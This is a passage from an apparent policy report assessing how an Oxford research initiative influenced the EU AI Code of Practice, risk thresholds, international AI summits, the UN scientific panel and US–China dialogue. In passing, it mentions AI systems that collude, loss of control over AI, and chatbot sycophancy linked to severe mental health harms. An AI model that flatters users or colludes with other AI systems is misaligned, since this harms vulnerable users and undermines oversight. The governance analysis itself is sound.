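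Marta Ziosi, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Initiative, was a vice-chair of the second working group. According to the AI Standards Hub, the group dealt with identifying and assessing risks, including through evaluations. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair, became a visiting fellow at the Initiative during the drafting. By December 2024, Leonie Koessler, a research affiliate, was on secondment to the European Commission's AI Office, where she continued to work on general-purpose AI regulation and risk management.

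Ziosi's role was an unusually direct kind of placement, since her group covered the subject she studied and she shared responsibility for the text. Her parts of the code are still hard to identify, because the chairs and vice-chairs presented each draft jointly and had to take account of comments from hundreds of people. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to accept the result. Koessler's contribution is even harder to identify, because civil servants rarely sign their work.

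Adoption would be stronger evidence, and the best candidate is perhaps the requirement to set thresholds for acceptable risk. In June 2024 Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. When the OECD consulted the public on thresholds that summer, the 45 participants recommended this paper more often than any other publication. Within months Koessler was at the AI Office and Anderljung, of GovAI, was a vice-chair. The final code requires signatories to set such thresholds.

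However, leading AI companies had already committed to thresholds at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the nuclear and aviation industries had long used them. The drafters could have taken the idea from any of these sources. Koessler and Anderljung were well placed to influence the details, but GovAI, where Schuett and Anderljung worked, would deserve at least as much of any credit for the paper as the Initiative would.

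### From the law to a company's rules

Article 55 requires a company to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not define how much risk is acceptable. The code breaks this duty into steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and two companion documents, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* and *Indicator Risk Treatment*, summarise most of these steps and compare them with companies' own policies.

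| Step | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Identify (Measure 2.1) | Follow a structured process to list the systemic risks, considering their nature and sources |
| Analyse (Measures 3.2 and 3.3) | Evaluate the model and work out how harm could happen, using state-of-the-art methods |
| Decide (Measure 4.1) | Set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them |
| Reduce (Measure 5.1) | Apply safeguards throughout the model's life so that the risks stay acceptable |
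| Secure (Commitment 6) | Protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity |

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the company must also consider developments beyond its own model, such as forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, and what experts and the public think about AI's effects on people.

OpenAI, a signatory, deals with these matters in its Preparedness Framework. The second version, dated April 2025, three months before the final code, makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for managing risks, and a board committee oversees the process. When a model crosses a high-risk threshold, OpenAI publishes some information about its tests and safeguards, though it may redact or summarise the details. The framework also committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

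A framework like this covers several of the code's steps, but Measure 4.1 is difficult because the thresholds in company frameworks mostly describe what a model can do, while the code is about risk. Suppose 50 criminal gangs a year attempt a certain kind of attack on hospitals and 2 per cent of them succeed, or one a year. Tests show that a new model would raise the success rate to 10 per cent. If every gang could use it, there would be five successful attacks a year, four more than without the model.

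If the company's safeguards stop 90 per cent of the gangs from getting help, only five gangs benefit and the model adds 0.4 attacks a year. The company could release the model if it had set its limit at 0.5. If the safeguards stopped only 80 per cent, the same model with the same capability would add 0.8 attacks a year, and the company would have to improve the safeguards before releasing it. To estimate the risk from the capability, the company needs to know how many attackers there are and how well its safeguards work, and it may not have good figures for either.

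### Risk tiers

In early 2025 the Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss this kind of reasoning. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Risk tiers are categories of expected harm, each with responses that the company decides in advance, from extra safeguards to stopping development. In one illustration, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable.

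Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates of risk wherever possible, as in nuclear safety and aviation. Cybersecurity is promising for this because organisations already report attacks, and because AI will probably cause small harms there before large ones, which gives forecasters something to learn from. Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to quantify. Where the error in an estimate would be too large, they would define tiers by scenarios, and where even that is impossible, by capabilities. They want companies to classify a model repeatedly, from before training until after release. AI safety institutes could supply information that companies lack, such as what malicious users can do.

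They also point out that society bears the combined risk from all developers, while each company assesses only its own. If every company uses different tiers, nobody can add up the risks. Ten companies could each stay within a limit of 0.5 extra attacks a year and together cause five. This is a good argument for common methods and perhaps for common limits, although the choice of limit is political. Caputo and colleagues note that, without regulation, companies are making that choice themselves.

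The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has written that the meeting "drew on, and fed into" the code. The meeting clearly drew on the code, since the memo cites the third draft, which already called for risk tiers. It plausibly fed into the code too, because it took place before the drafters had finished and several participants knew the process well. But the Initiative does not identify anything in the code that changed as a result.

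### What experts think of thresholds

In a larger study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts what thresholds should look like and who should set them. They invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, to take part in September and October 2024, and 166 did. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

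| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
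| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts liked thresholds but did not trust them enough to make release decisions automatic, mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable. They were unenthusiastic about compute thresholds, except as a reason to look more closely at a model.

Private-sector participants gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They also tended to reject separate thresholds for open models, while the others supported them. These differences rest on few private-sector participants, about 25 if their reported share refers to the 116 people who finished the survey.

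Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and their long list of questions about how to design thresholds may have implied that they were. Many people in the OECD's network also work on AI policy, so the survey is weak evidence of what engineers or the public would accept.

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, the company sets its own thresholds, but company-only thresholds were the least popular of the survey's 98 statements. The code is milder than that statement because a signatory has to justify its thresholds and the AI Office can question them, but it is still far from the panels that the experts preferred. The survey came out in August 2025, the month after the code, too late for its publication to affect the drafting much.

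### Company frameworks beside established standards

Two other studies examined how far companies were from what regulators might expect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matched the 16 safety commitments in the code's third draft with leading companies' public documents about their practices. Such a comparison can answer the complaint that a measure is unrealistic by showing that some companies already say they do it. But companies may not follow the practices they publish, and may follow others they haven't published. The Initiative posted the study on 11 July 2025, one day after the final code was released, so the published version could help companies prepare but came too late for the drafters to use.

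The second study, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with standards used in other industries. These were general standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and others on product safety and medical devices.

They found that the company frameworks and the general standards each covered things the other lacked. The frameworks identified specific dangers and the test results that would trigger action, and some provided for incident reports and outside testing, which the standards covered poorly or not at all. But the frameworks often failed to define risk, explain why thresholds were set where they were, or connect test results with the likelihood and severity of harm. Most were also vague about resources. A standard such as ISO 31000 makes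 top management accountable and directs it to provide enough staff and money, whereas a framework may name a responsible officer without specifying that officer's resources.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the two. This would help with the code, because providers can rely on the code only until formal European standards exist. But such standards take years to write and committees revise them slowly, so combined standards will be hard to keep current.

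*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) measured a similar gap by scoring 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. Both have signed the code. The scores measure what companies have written down, not how safe their models are, and a young industry will naturally do badly on criteria from older ones. Even so, they suggest that companies would need to write much more before an outsider could hold them to their frameworks.

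### Unsolved problems and the "state of the art"

Ziosi finished her work on the code in 2025 and now leads the Initiative's work on best practices. The first large product was a list of what nobody yet knows how to do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed the literature on five stages of the process: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The 29 authors sorted the problems they found into three kinds:

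- Scientists have not agreed on an answer.
- AI companies' practice conflicts with established risk management.
- People agree on what to do, but companies do not do it properly.

The distinction helps a regulator because each kind of gap needs a different remedy. More research may settle a scientific question, while a company that ignores an agreed practice needs pressure to follow it. One gap concerns misuse. Under general standards, an organisation should state what its product is for, but a frontier model has countless uses and its abilities depend on the tools people connect to it. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

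The paper offers no solutions, and it warns against counting the problems to judge which areas are in the best shape. An area may have few entries because researchers understand it too poorly to describe its problems. To keep the project manageable, the paper also leaves out monitoring and record-keeping, although a regulator would depend on both.

The second paper of 2026 is about the code's requirement that signatories use the "state of the art" in model evaluations and risk modelling. The code defines this as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". The drafters chose a standard that changes as methods improve so that they would not have to keep rewriting the code. But neither the code nor the Act explains how to decide what is at the forefront, or who decides when experts disagree.

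Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, argue that companies' usual practice cannot determine what counts as state of the art. If it did, companies could keep the standard low by all using the same weak test. Instead, anyone should be able to propose a better method, and it should count as state of the art if companies can use it, its benefits are in proportion to its burden, and independent experts can check the claims made for it.

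Suppose a university laboratory discovers that a common test misses a dangerous ability unless the tester gives the model extra tools. Under the proposal, the laboratory would send its evidence to the AI Office through a secure channel. The Office, with advice from its Scientific Panel where necessary, would consider whether companies could run the new test at a reasonable cost and whether others had reproduced the result. If the Office approved the new test, it would announce the change. A signatory that kept using the old test would then no longer comply with the code.

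The Future Society co-wrote the memo, and its summary, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), adds that the AI Office should keep a register of approved methods, with restricted access to sensitive details. Without a register, companies could not know when their obligations had changed. However, the process would favour those with access to the best models, usually the developers, because an outside laboratory cannot show that a test works on a model it is not allowed to examine.

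Such a register from the AI Office would be good evidence of adoption. Ziosi's name on the memo does not make it an official interpretation, even though she helped to draft the code. Specialists have made at least some use of the memo so far. Jackson, Murray and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, though three of them had also worked on the memo.

### Objections to the code

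Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *EU AI Act* that the code's detailed instructions on compliance and audits may clash with the way a company already divides responsibility. In their comparison with ISO standards, Ziosi and her colleagues similarly found little guidance on how to adapt the division of responsibility to companies with different structures, such as Google and Microsoft, which develop AI alongside many other products.

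The Commission replies that the code reduces uncertainty for those who sign, and that others may comply by different means. This is a fair answer to Latham & Watkins but only a partial answer to Meta, because a company that thinks the code demands too much cannot be sure the AI Office will accept less.

Others think the code demands too little. The law firm Paul, Weiss called the duty to have a copyright policy "fairly loose" because the code prescribes little about its contents. Letting companies choose their own risk thresholds also invites the conflict of interest that worried the survey's experts. The drafters' best defence is probably that nobody else could have set the thresholds in 2025, though this defence will weaken as risk measurement improves. A regulator without reliable ways to measure risk would have had trouble defending numerical limits, and the AI Office can at least challenge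 the thresholds that companies must justify to it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are another concern. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the code covers models that keep learning as they work, and AI systems that collude or fail to coordinate with one another. The code is therefore somewhat better prepared than is suggested by the title of an article The Future Society has publicised, "The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents".

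Scientists' most basic objection is that nobody knows how well the code's measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the research by an international group of experts, found only limited evidence that AI risk management practices work in the real world. It lists the code among several new instruments that are making these practices more uniform. Uniformity would make it easier to compare companies and learn what works, but could also spread a mistaken method to all of them.

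### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models on the market before the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027. That exemption matters less each month because developers replace their leading models so often.

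The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a recall under these powers yet. It may be settling problems privately, since the AI Office also chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the code. When the code appeared, Prović (2025) wrote in *From Code to Compliance* that its success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. The AI Office needs people who can tell a sound evaluation from a poor one, and it competes for them with the companies it supervises. Until it challenges a company's thresholds or tests and publishes the outcome, outsiders must judge compliance mainly from what the companies choose to disclose.

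## AI summits and the UN scientific panel

No international body can order a company to hand over information about a model, as the European Union can. Since 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI mainly at a series of summits whose results are not binding. Researchers at the Initiative have tried to influence how these summits work and how governments get scientific advice on the risks of AI.

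| Summit | Date | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | 16 AI developers made voluntary safety commitments |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | 61 countries signed a declaration on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not |
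| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | 89 signatories, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI |

Counts of the New Delhi signatories differ slightly. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) gives the total of 89, while *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page that also gives the Paris figure, lists 88 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

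The summits grew from about 100 participants at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026). Another Brookings article, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), puts the New Delhi figure at 300,000. Over the same period, the summits' focus moved away from severe risks. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention frontier AI, and companies' promises there had much less to do with severe risks than those made in Seoul, as IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes.

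### A proposal for two tracks

A week before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) warned that the series might lose its focus. Lucia Velasco, a doctoral researcher at the Initiative and a former adviser to the Spanish government, led a group of 30 authors that included Trager, Yoshua Bengio, two employees of Google DeepMind and several researchers based in China. Organisers of the earlier summits contributed at a workshop.

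Velasco and colleagues considered the first two summits a success. No other forum specialised in their subject, and the summits were close enough together to hold participants to their promises. In Seoul, for example, companies agreed to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, was partly judging his own work, since he had led Britain's work on Bletchley and been one of its chief negotiators for Seoul.

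The paper attributed the weakness to how governments ran the series. It had no permanent staff, no rules on membership and no settled way to choose a host. Each host decided whom to invite and picked topics that suited its national priorities. Britain knew a lot about frontier AI safety, but later hosts might not. The G7, the UN and other bodies were also taking up AI, so political leaders might lose interest in summits that covered the same ground.

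They considered three possible subjects for the series. It could deal only with the safety of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful available. It could also cover the benefits of those systems, as the Seoul summit had. Or it could cover AI in general, as France planned to do with sessions on work and culture. They preferred the second option because the first might seem too negative, and the third would bring in many more companies and old disputes about topics like social media. They cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a treaty that succeeded partly because it had a clear scope. The comparison is imperfect because the protocol restricted known chemicals, while governments still disagree about which AI risks are serious.

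The proposed summit would have two tracks. In Track 1, countries with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI, and the leading AI companies could attend as observers. Any political declaration would come mainly from this track. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* names 15 countries and the EU as likely Track 1 members, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. In Track 2, a wider group of countries would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public, and the host would set the agenda.

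Track 1 members would also run the series. They would choose hosts from among themselves two years ahead, rotating between regions, and a committee of members would maintain a multi-year plan. The previous, current and next hosts would prepare each summit together, an arrangement known as a troika. A small permanent staff would keep records and check whether participants had fulfilled their promises.

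Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva, but under these rules it could not have applied, because it is not on the list of likely members. Yet the paper also favours neutral venues, so that rival powers will attend, and Switzerland is an obvious one. The rule on hosts is therefore probably too strict.

### What governments did with the advice

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (July 2026), Velasco, Schuler and colleagues welcomed the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi and the early choice of hosts, but argued that the summits' informal organisation still limited their long-term effect on policy. The table compares the original recommendations with what has happened since.

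| Recommendation from 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep advanced AI as the core subject | The New Delhi Declaration does not mention frontier AI |
| Divide the summit into two tracks | Not adopted |
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Hosts named up to 2028 |
| Have successive hosts work together | The 2028 host will co-chair the 2027 summit |
| Create a small permanent secretariat | Arrangements remain ad hoc |
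| Agree an agenda for several years | Each host still sets its own |
| Hold annual summits with technical meetings between them | The authors are still calling for the technical meetings |
| Work regularly with the UN | The 2027 summit will adjoin a UN agency's conference |

The progress is mostly in planning. Switzerland announced in New Delhi that it would host the 2027 summit, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit (Middle East AI News, *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*, 2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that Swiss officials want the work of one summit to carry over to the next. These plans resemble the advice from Oxford, but no official source credits the memo, and the Swiss government had its own reasons to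 bid, including Geneva's role as a centre of diplomacy.

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, an annual conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) gives the summit's two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. These roughly match the subjects of the two proposed tracks, but the Swiss plan does not create a smaller group of states to negotiate on frontier AI, which was the main purpose of separating the tracks.

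The gaps between summits have grown from under seven months to nearly nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. In an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative newsletter after the Paris summit, de Zoete called for a summit every six months, even if it was small or partly online, because companies had begun to release new models every quarter. This went further than the memo he had co-written, which proposed technical meetings that would have been an easier way to keep up.

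Other events have overtaken part of the original argument. When the memo came out, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was only a plan. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and all 193 member states could take part. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowded summer. Within about six weeks, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies, the UN held its dialogue, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these deals only with frontier AI, so the gap that Velasco and colleagues identified still exists. But each takes up the time of the same ministers and officials, so support for a permanent secretariat may be harder to win than in 2025.

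### Meetings in Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

The Initiative has also organised events around the summits. In Paris it launched *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report on how countries could act together to make AI safe. Its partners were the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. Two affiliates, Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, presented the report at a side event. Trager spoke on panels with Jade Leung of the British AI institute, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and officials from the OECD and Singapore.

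Before the New Delhi summit, the Initiative held a closed meeting in the city called "Science, Safety and Society" with Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. India's IT ministry designated it an official pre-summit event. Attendees included the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, and Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official who also ran the national AI programme. Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) cites the meeting as evidence that the Initiative was "helping set the agenda" for the summit.

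That claim is too strong. The designation shows that the ministry considered the meeting useful or at least harmless, and the guest list shows that the Initiative could reach people close to the decisions. But the meeting was one of many. According to Observer Research Foundation's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the foundation alone drew on 22 such events between August 2025 and January 2026. The declaration that followed left out frontier AI, the subject the Initiative most wanted to keep. It did include trust and safety among its seven themes, according to EnterpriseAM. The meeting may have helped with that, but so may many others.

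Closed meetings leave little public record, but officials can speak more freely in them, and organisers can learn what a government would refuse before formal talks begin. Public panels are easier to document but often less informative. Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance*, a record of a session that Trager moderated, notes that the panellists built on each other's points rather than disagreeing. The audience would therefore have learned little about where governments' positions conflict.

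At the ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2025, the Initiative organised three panels on AI safety in the main programme and held two workshops on secure and trustworthy AI. Officials from France, Japan and Singapore attended the workshops, as did staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and standards bodies. The Initiative also planned an ITU-supported platform where countries could share knowledge about AI security and find help with their own institutions.

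The two organisations then co-wrote the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It recommends making the summit series more formal, as the memo had eight months earlier. Because the Initiative helped write the report and was partly repeating its own advice, the recommendation is weaker evidence of its influence than one a UN agency had made independently. It does show that the ITU, which will run the conference alongside the Geneva summit, was willing to publish the idea under its own name.

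### Rigour and legitimacy in scientific assessment

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a report on the science of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chaired the writing team, which the British institute hosted. *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes the wider group of experts and representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Meanwhile, the UN was planning its own scientific panel, so the two bodies might have ended up doing the same work.

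In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment and the Initiative jointly published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which proposed dividing the assessment of AI between the UN and another organisation. According to the summary in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, the UN would build consensus among governments on the broad policy questions that AI raises. The other organisation would rely on academic experts to assess the extreme risks of powerful AI. It would publish more often than the UN, and its findings would inform the UN's work.

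The division responds to a trade-off between rigour and legitimacy. A small group of specialists can choose its members for their expertise, keep to a few questions and publish when the evidence changes, but a government that had no say in choosing them can easily dismiss a finding it dislikes. Governments find it harder to reject the conclusions of a body they helped to create, but negotiating its membership and mandate takes time, and they may choose people for their nationality or push for vague wording on sensitive points.

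Delay is a particular problem in this field. The UN panel's first report estimates that the length of software task an AI agent can handle doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 each year. A chapter on what agents can do may therefore be badly out of date before the next annual report replaces it, while one on how AI affects human rights law will probably last longer. This supports having separate schedules for different questions.

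An advisory body that the secretary-general set up in 2023 recommended the UN panel and a global dialogue, and member states included both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the terms, which Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process". The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution in August 2025, a year after the paper by Pouget and colleagues.

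| | UN process proposed in 2024 | Specialist body proposed in 2024 | UN panel as created |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Build consensus among governments | Assess evidence | Assess evidence, without policy recommendations so far |
| **Subject** | Broad policy questions | Extreme risks of powerful AI | Seven fields, including science, the economy, security and human rights |
| **People** | Governments, with independent and official experts | Mainly academics | 40 members from all five UN regions |
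| **Pace** | Slower | Faster | Annual reports, with short papers on single topics between them |
| **Link to politics** | Direct | Through the UN process | Reports inform the Global Dialogue |

The actual panel combines features of both proposed bodies. It has the broad scope and regional balance of the UN process, but it assesses evidence, as the specialist body would, and leaves seeking consensus to the Global Dialogue. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's credibility with governments that disagree about policy, but it leaves ministers to decide how to act on its findings.

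Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in *Tech Policy Press* that the UN panel's preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more positive, and thought the report had extended the UN's attention beyond helping poorer countries to safety and security. They also noted that the panel, which has a three-year mandate, will outlast the dialogue it was meant to inform unless states extend the dialogue. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

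The world now has two assessments, roughly as Pouget and colleagues recommended, because the *International AI Safety Report* has continued beside the UN panel. Their paper probably did not cause this. The British government had already started the report, and Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) described the UN's commitment to the panel a month before the paper appeared. The two assessments are also not fully separate, because Bengio leads both. He can easily carry findings from the report to the UN, but a government that distrusts his judgement will not regard one assessment as a fully independent check on the other.

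Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, later moved to the British institute to work on the *International AI Safety Report*, the nearest existing equivalent of the specialist body she had proposed. Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the report's first edition, joined the Initiative as an affiliate in 2025. These moves give the Initiative's researchers good access to the people who write the report. They do not show that the report's structure is based on the paper, particularly as the report already existed when Dennis arrived.

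### The case for a wider agenda

Many governments do not want international work on AI to concentrate on extreme risks. Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 submissions on what the Dialogue should discuss. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, skills or strong institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the governments' answer matters most because governments have to agree to any result.

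Their preference was already evident in 2024, when more than 140 countries co-sponsored a UN resolution on capacity-building, compared with 125 for an earlier one on safe and trustworthy AI, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for the other 191 member states. For most of them, missing out on AI is therefore a more immediate concern than losing control of it.

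Some of the harms are also immediate. The panel documented links between severe mental health problems and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A summit devoted to future systems might neglect such problems. Scholars have objected to both how the summits work and what they discuss. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, find that academics and civil society groups have more opportunities to attend but still have little meaningful part in them. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment' or largely symbolic* (2024), Xiaolan Fu, a professor of technology and development at Oxford, wanted safety research to take account of conditions in low-income countries.

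Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a separate track for advanced AI could divide the field artificially. They answer that these systems have distinctive risks, that no other forum specialises in them, and that poorer countries already take part in the global bodies that deal with AI more broadly. A small group can also reach agreement more easily than a universal one. Track 2 would give other countries a place to discuss the benefits. The Initiative's website also lists a 2024 paper on how the global majority could take part in developing and governing AI.

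This is a good argument for Track 1's focus on frontier AI, but it doesn't justify the narrow membership as well. The New Delhi summit bore out the paper's concern that a broad summit would neglect frontier AI. But the likely members of Track 1 include no country from Africa or Latin America. Even Kenya is missing, though it attended the Bletchley summit and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. The UN panel concluded that countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it. Kenya could discuss the benefits of AI in Track 2 while other countries negotiated about the risks, some of which Kenyans would also bear. Giving each region a few seats would make Track 1 much easier to defend and only slightly larger.

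Wider participation may not be the main reason that frontier AI dropped off the agenda. The United States did not sign the modest declaration in Paris but joined a voluntary one in New Delhi. Its representative at the Global Dialogue spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. A smaller summit would still need American consent to discuss limits on frontier AI, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* itself treats political will as more important than institutional design.

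## Finding topics for talks between the United States and China

Any international limit on frontier AI would need the United States and China to agree, but their governments have rarely discussed the risks of AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American export controls on AI chips. In November 2024 the presidents agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not announce another AI dialogue until May 2026.

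Unofficial meetings continued in the meantime. Diplomats call official talks Track I and unofficial ones Track II. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, defines Track II as informal contact between private citizens or groups. Researchers cannot commit a government to anything, so they can raise ideas that an official could not mention without seeming to offer a concession. They can also keep meeting when governments stop. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended official talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, as the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. He cites a count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. The drawback of Track II is that participants do not have to carry out what they agree.

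The Initiative published two papers in 2025 on what talks between the United States and China should cover. One is about subjects on which the two countries already agree, and the other is about subjects that rivals could work on together without revealing much to each other.

### Common ground in policy documents

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 documents from the two countries' governments and AI companies. A peer-reviewed version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), followed that June. It covers 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which the team read in the original languages. They sorted the contents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. For each category, they asked whether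 both countries recognised the same risk or favoured the same way of governing AI, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found strong or moderate overlap on subjects including the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of AI systems and the need to involve many kinds of people in governance.

The January report turned these findings into four recommendations, each for a different set of participants.

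| Who should talk | About what |
|---|---|
| The two governments | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and how to keep such capabilities from non-state actors such as terrorists |
| Governments and companies, through standards bodies | Reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) |
| Industry groups | Content provenance, meaning ways to show where an image or text came from |
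| Researchers and others in Track II | New approaches to safety and governance on which the two countries may agree |

What governments and companies publish may differ from what they would accept in a negotiation. The same word can also stand for different aims. In July 2026 Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI, and Kimmel points out that such terms can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. An overlap on "reliability" is therefore a good reason to put the subject on an agenda, but weak evidence that the two sides want the same thing.

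Siddiqui and colleagues set aside topics that either side would find too sensitive or that were tied to existing disputes. The peer-reviewed version does not list the excluded topics, but chip export controls are an obvious candidate, given what happened in Geneva. Leaving export controls out should make meetings calmer, but they are what China most wanted to complain about, so its officials may not accept an agenda without them. Kimmel answers that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic talks and should keep them there.

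### What a rival could gain from joint research

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Preventing an accidental war benefited both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this precedent but also explains that sharing is harder with AI, because some safety methods also make a model more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training.

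Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint research. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's infrastructure. It could also let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rate four areas of research against these risks.

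| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
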